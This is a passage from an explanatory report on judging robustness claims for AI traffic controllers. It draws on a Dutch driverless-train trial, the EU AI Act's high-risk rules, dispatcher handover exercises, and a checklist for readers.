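**A stated operating range** lists the conditions for which the developers designed and tested the system. A Dutch trial of a driverless train shows how to derive one limit of such a range. In *Results of automatically stabling a train*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) calculated the distance the train needs to stop after its sensors register an obstacle, allowing one second for the system to react.

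| Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m |
| 34 km/h | 50 m |
| 80 km/h | 247 m |

The stereo camera consistently detected a mannequin in a reflective vest at up to 50 metres, so the collision avoidance system could cover speeds up to 34 km/h in good visibility, though this limit depends on the test conditions. Between stations, the train ran at up to 80 km/h, too fast to stop within the camera's range. For a bus controller, the operating range might specify the longest headway, the smallest share of buses reporting their positions, and whether the road must be open.

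The system has to detect conditions outside the range while the controller is running. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend checking for data drift, a significant change from the data used in training. They also describe certificates that guarantee a model's output will not change if its input changes by less than a stated amount. When the guaranteed margin is too small, the system can switch to a fallback or ask for human help.

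A certificate of this kind has the same weakness as a mild perturbation test. The even-headway rule limits the effect of small errors, since a 20-second error in one headway changes the hold by at most 10 seconds, but it does not prevent the mistaken hold described earlier, when a bus disappears from the data. A guarantee that the decision stays the same also does not show that the decision is still right after a road has closed. The software therefore also needs direct checks, such as comparing the number of buses in the data with the number on duty.

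**Staged trials** reveal problems that the simulator omits. The Dutch train first passed laboratory tests, then ran without passengers between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The train completed 49 autonomous runs totalling 9 hours 45 minutes, with a safety driver on board and the existing train protection in use. Safety drivers had to intervene in some early approaches to obstacles, but not after engineers fixed the integration problems.

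Even if nothing had gone wrong, a trial of 9 hours 45 minutes could rule out only failure rates above about one every three hours. The trial was valuable because it tested how the parts worked together and exposed faults that engineers could fix. Braakman and colleagues limit their conclusions to normal operation because they excluded equipment failures and other degraded conditions. A bus operator could start similarly, first recording a controller's recommendations without acting on them, then letting supervisors use them on one route. Before each stage, the operator should state which results would end the trial. The operator has to keep monitoring the controller afterwards, because retraining, a new timetable or a change in demand can invalidate the earlier tests.

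### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats road and rail differently. As adopted in 2024, its list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or that endangers people or property if it fails. A signal controller might qualify, depending on how much protection the conflict monitor provides. Software that only spaces out buses would normally fall outside the definition.

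Railways are not on that list. AI can still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by EU rail law and that product needs an outside conformity assessment. But the Act then exempts it from most of the direct duties, and the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under rail law. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications are high-risk and face stringent requirements, but they leave out this exemption.

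Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers may achieve through backups or fail-safe plans. The article sets no maximum failure rate and does not list disruptions to test. Tjhay and colleagues likewise note that the Act lacks detailed assessment methods. A claim of compliance with Article 15 would therefore not show which disruptions a controller can handle.

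Developers also have longer to comply than the original Act allowed. According to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Do dispatchers make the problem go away?

Operators may reply that a controller's behaviour in a disruption hardly matters because dispatchers take over anyway. They are partly right. Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* that people still resolve most major rail disruptions manually, under time pressure. DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant is in use in four busy regions and makes a recommendation every minute. Staff remain responsible for the final decision and the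 safety check, according to Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology*.

But a dispatcher has to notice the disruption before taking over, and the controller stays in charge until then. In the earlier closure example, one-minute holds at ten stops cut the average wait from 15 minutes to 11.3. If the controller does nothing and the dispatcher takes over after the buses ahead have passed five of those stops, the best achievable average is 12.8 minutes, so the late handover loses about 40 percent of the possible improvement. If the controller ordered the wrong holds in the meantime, the dispatcher would be in a worse position than if it had done nothing.

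Stopping is a simpler fallback for a train than for a bus route. In the Dutch trial, a remote driver could brake the train, switch to remote driving once it had stopped, and continue the journey. The switch also worked after an automatic stop. A bus route has no equivalent pause, because passengers keep arriving while the dispatcher works out what has happened. The bus controller should therefore switch to a simple rule, or stop issuing holds, until a person takes control. The tester should run that fallback through the same disruptions as the controller.

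A safety case cannot assume that the dispatcher will be as reliable as a device rated to a safety integrity level (SIL). EN 50126-2 allows SILs only for electronic functions. A railway can still rely on trained staff, but it needs evidence that they can do the job with the information and time available.

That evidence has to come from exercises with real dispatchers. *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (Europe's Rail, 2025) sets out tests for a Czech regional line, including logging in to remote control and transferring control. Each test has starting conditions, steps and an expected outcome. *BP report from mainline capacity assessment including testing OC* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes demonstrations with people in the loop to check how traffic management works with automatic train operation.

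An exercise for a bus controller could begin with an unannounced loss of bus location data during the peak. The tester would record how long a group of dispatchers took to notice it, whether the screen showed which holds were still in force, and how long the route took to recover. A second group could manage the same event without the controller. If the first group did worse, the controller would have made the disruption harder to manage, even though people took over. Some exercises should involve several routes at once, because a dispatcher may be able to restore service on one route but not on six.

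The reply is therefore sound only if such exercises show that the handover works in time. Without them, nobody has tested the system that will run during a disruption.

### A checklist for readers of a robustness claim

1. **What changed in the test?** Random demand and speed are different from a closed road, a missing vehicle or a lost data feed.
2. **Had the controller trained on similar events?** Look for whole types of disruption that its developers had not seen.
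3. **What was the baseline?** It should have the same vehicles, information and permitted actions.
4. **How does the score work?** Find the formula, check what it leaves out, and ask whether extra demand alone could raise it.
5. **What happened in the worst runs?** Look for the worst-5% average, the maximum gap and the number of runs that never recovered.
6. **How many runs were there, and how many separately trained controllers?** Many tests of one trained copy do not show that the training method is reliable.
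7. **Could anyone have done better?** The avoidable loss separates a poor decision from a hopeless situation.
8. **Where does the failure rate come from?** Failures in hand-picked or searched scenarios do not give one unless the tester corrects for how often those events occur.
9. **Is the failure a long wait or a physical hazard?** Only a hazard rate belongs beside a SIL.
10. **Who or what takes over outside the operating range?** Ask for results from tests of the detection, the fallback rule and the handover to dispatchers.
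11. **What has changed since the test?** A retrained controller or a new timetable may need new evidence.
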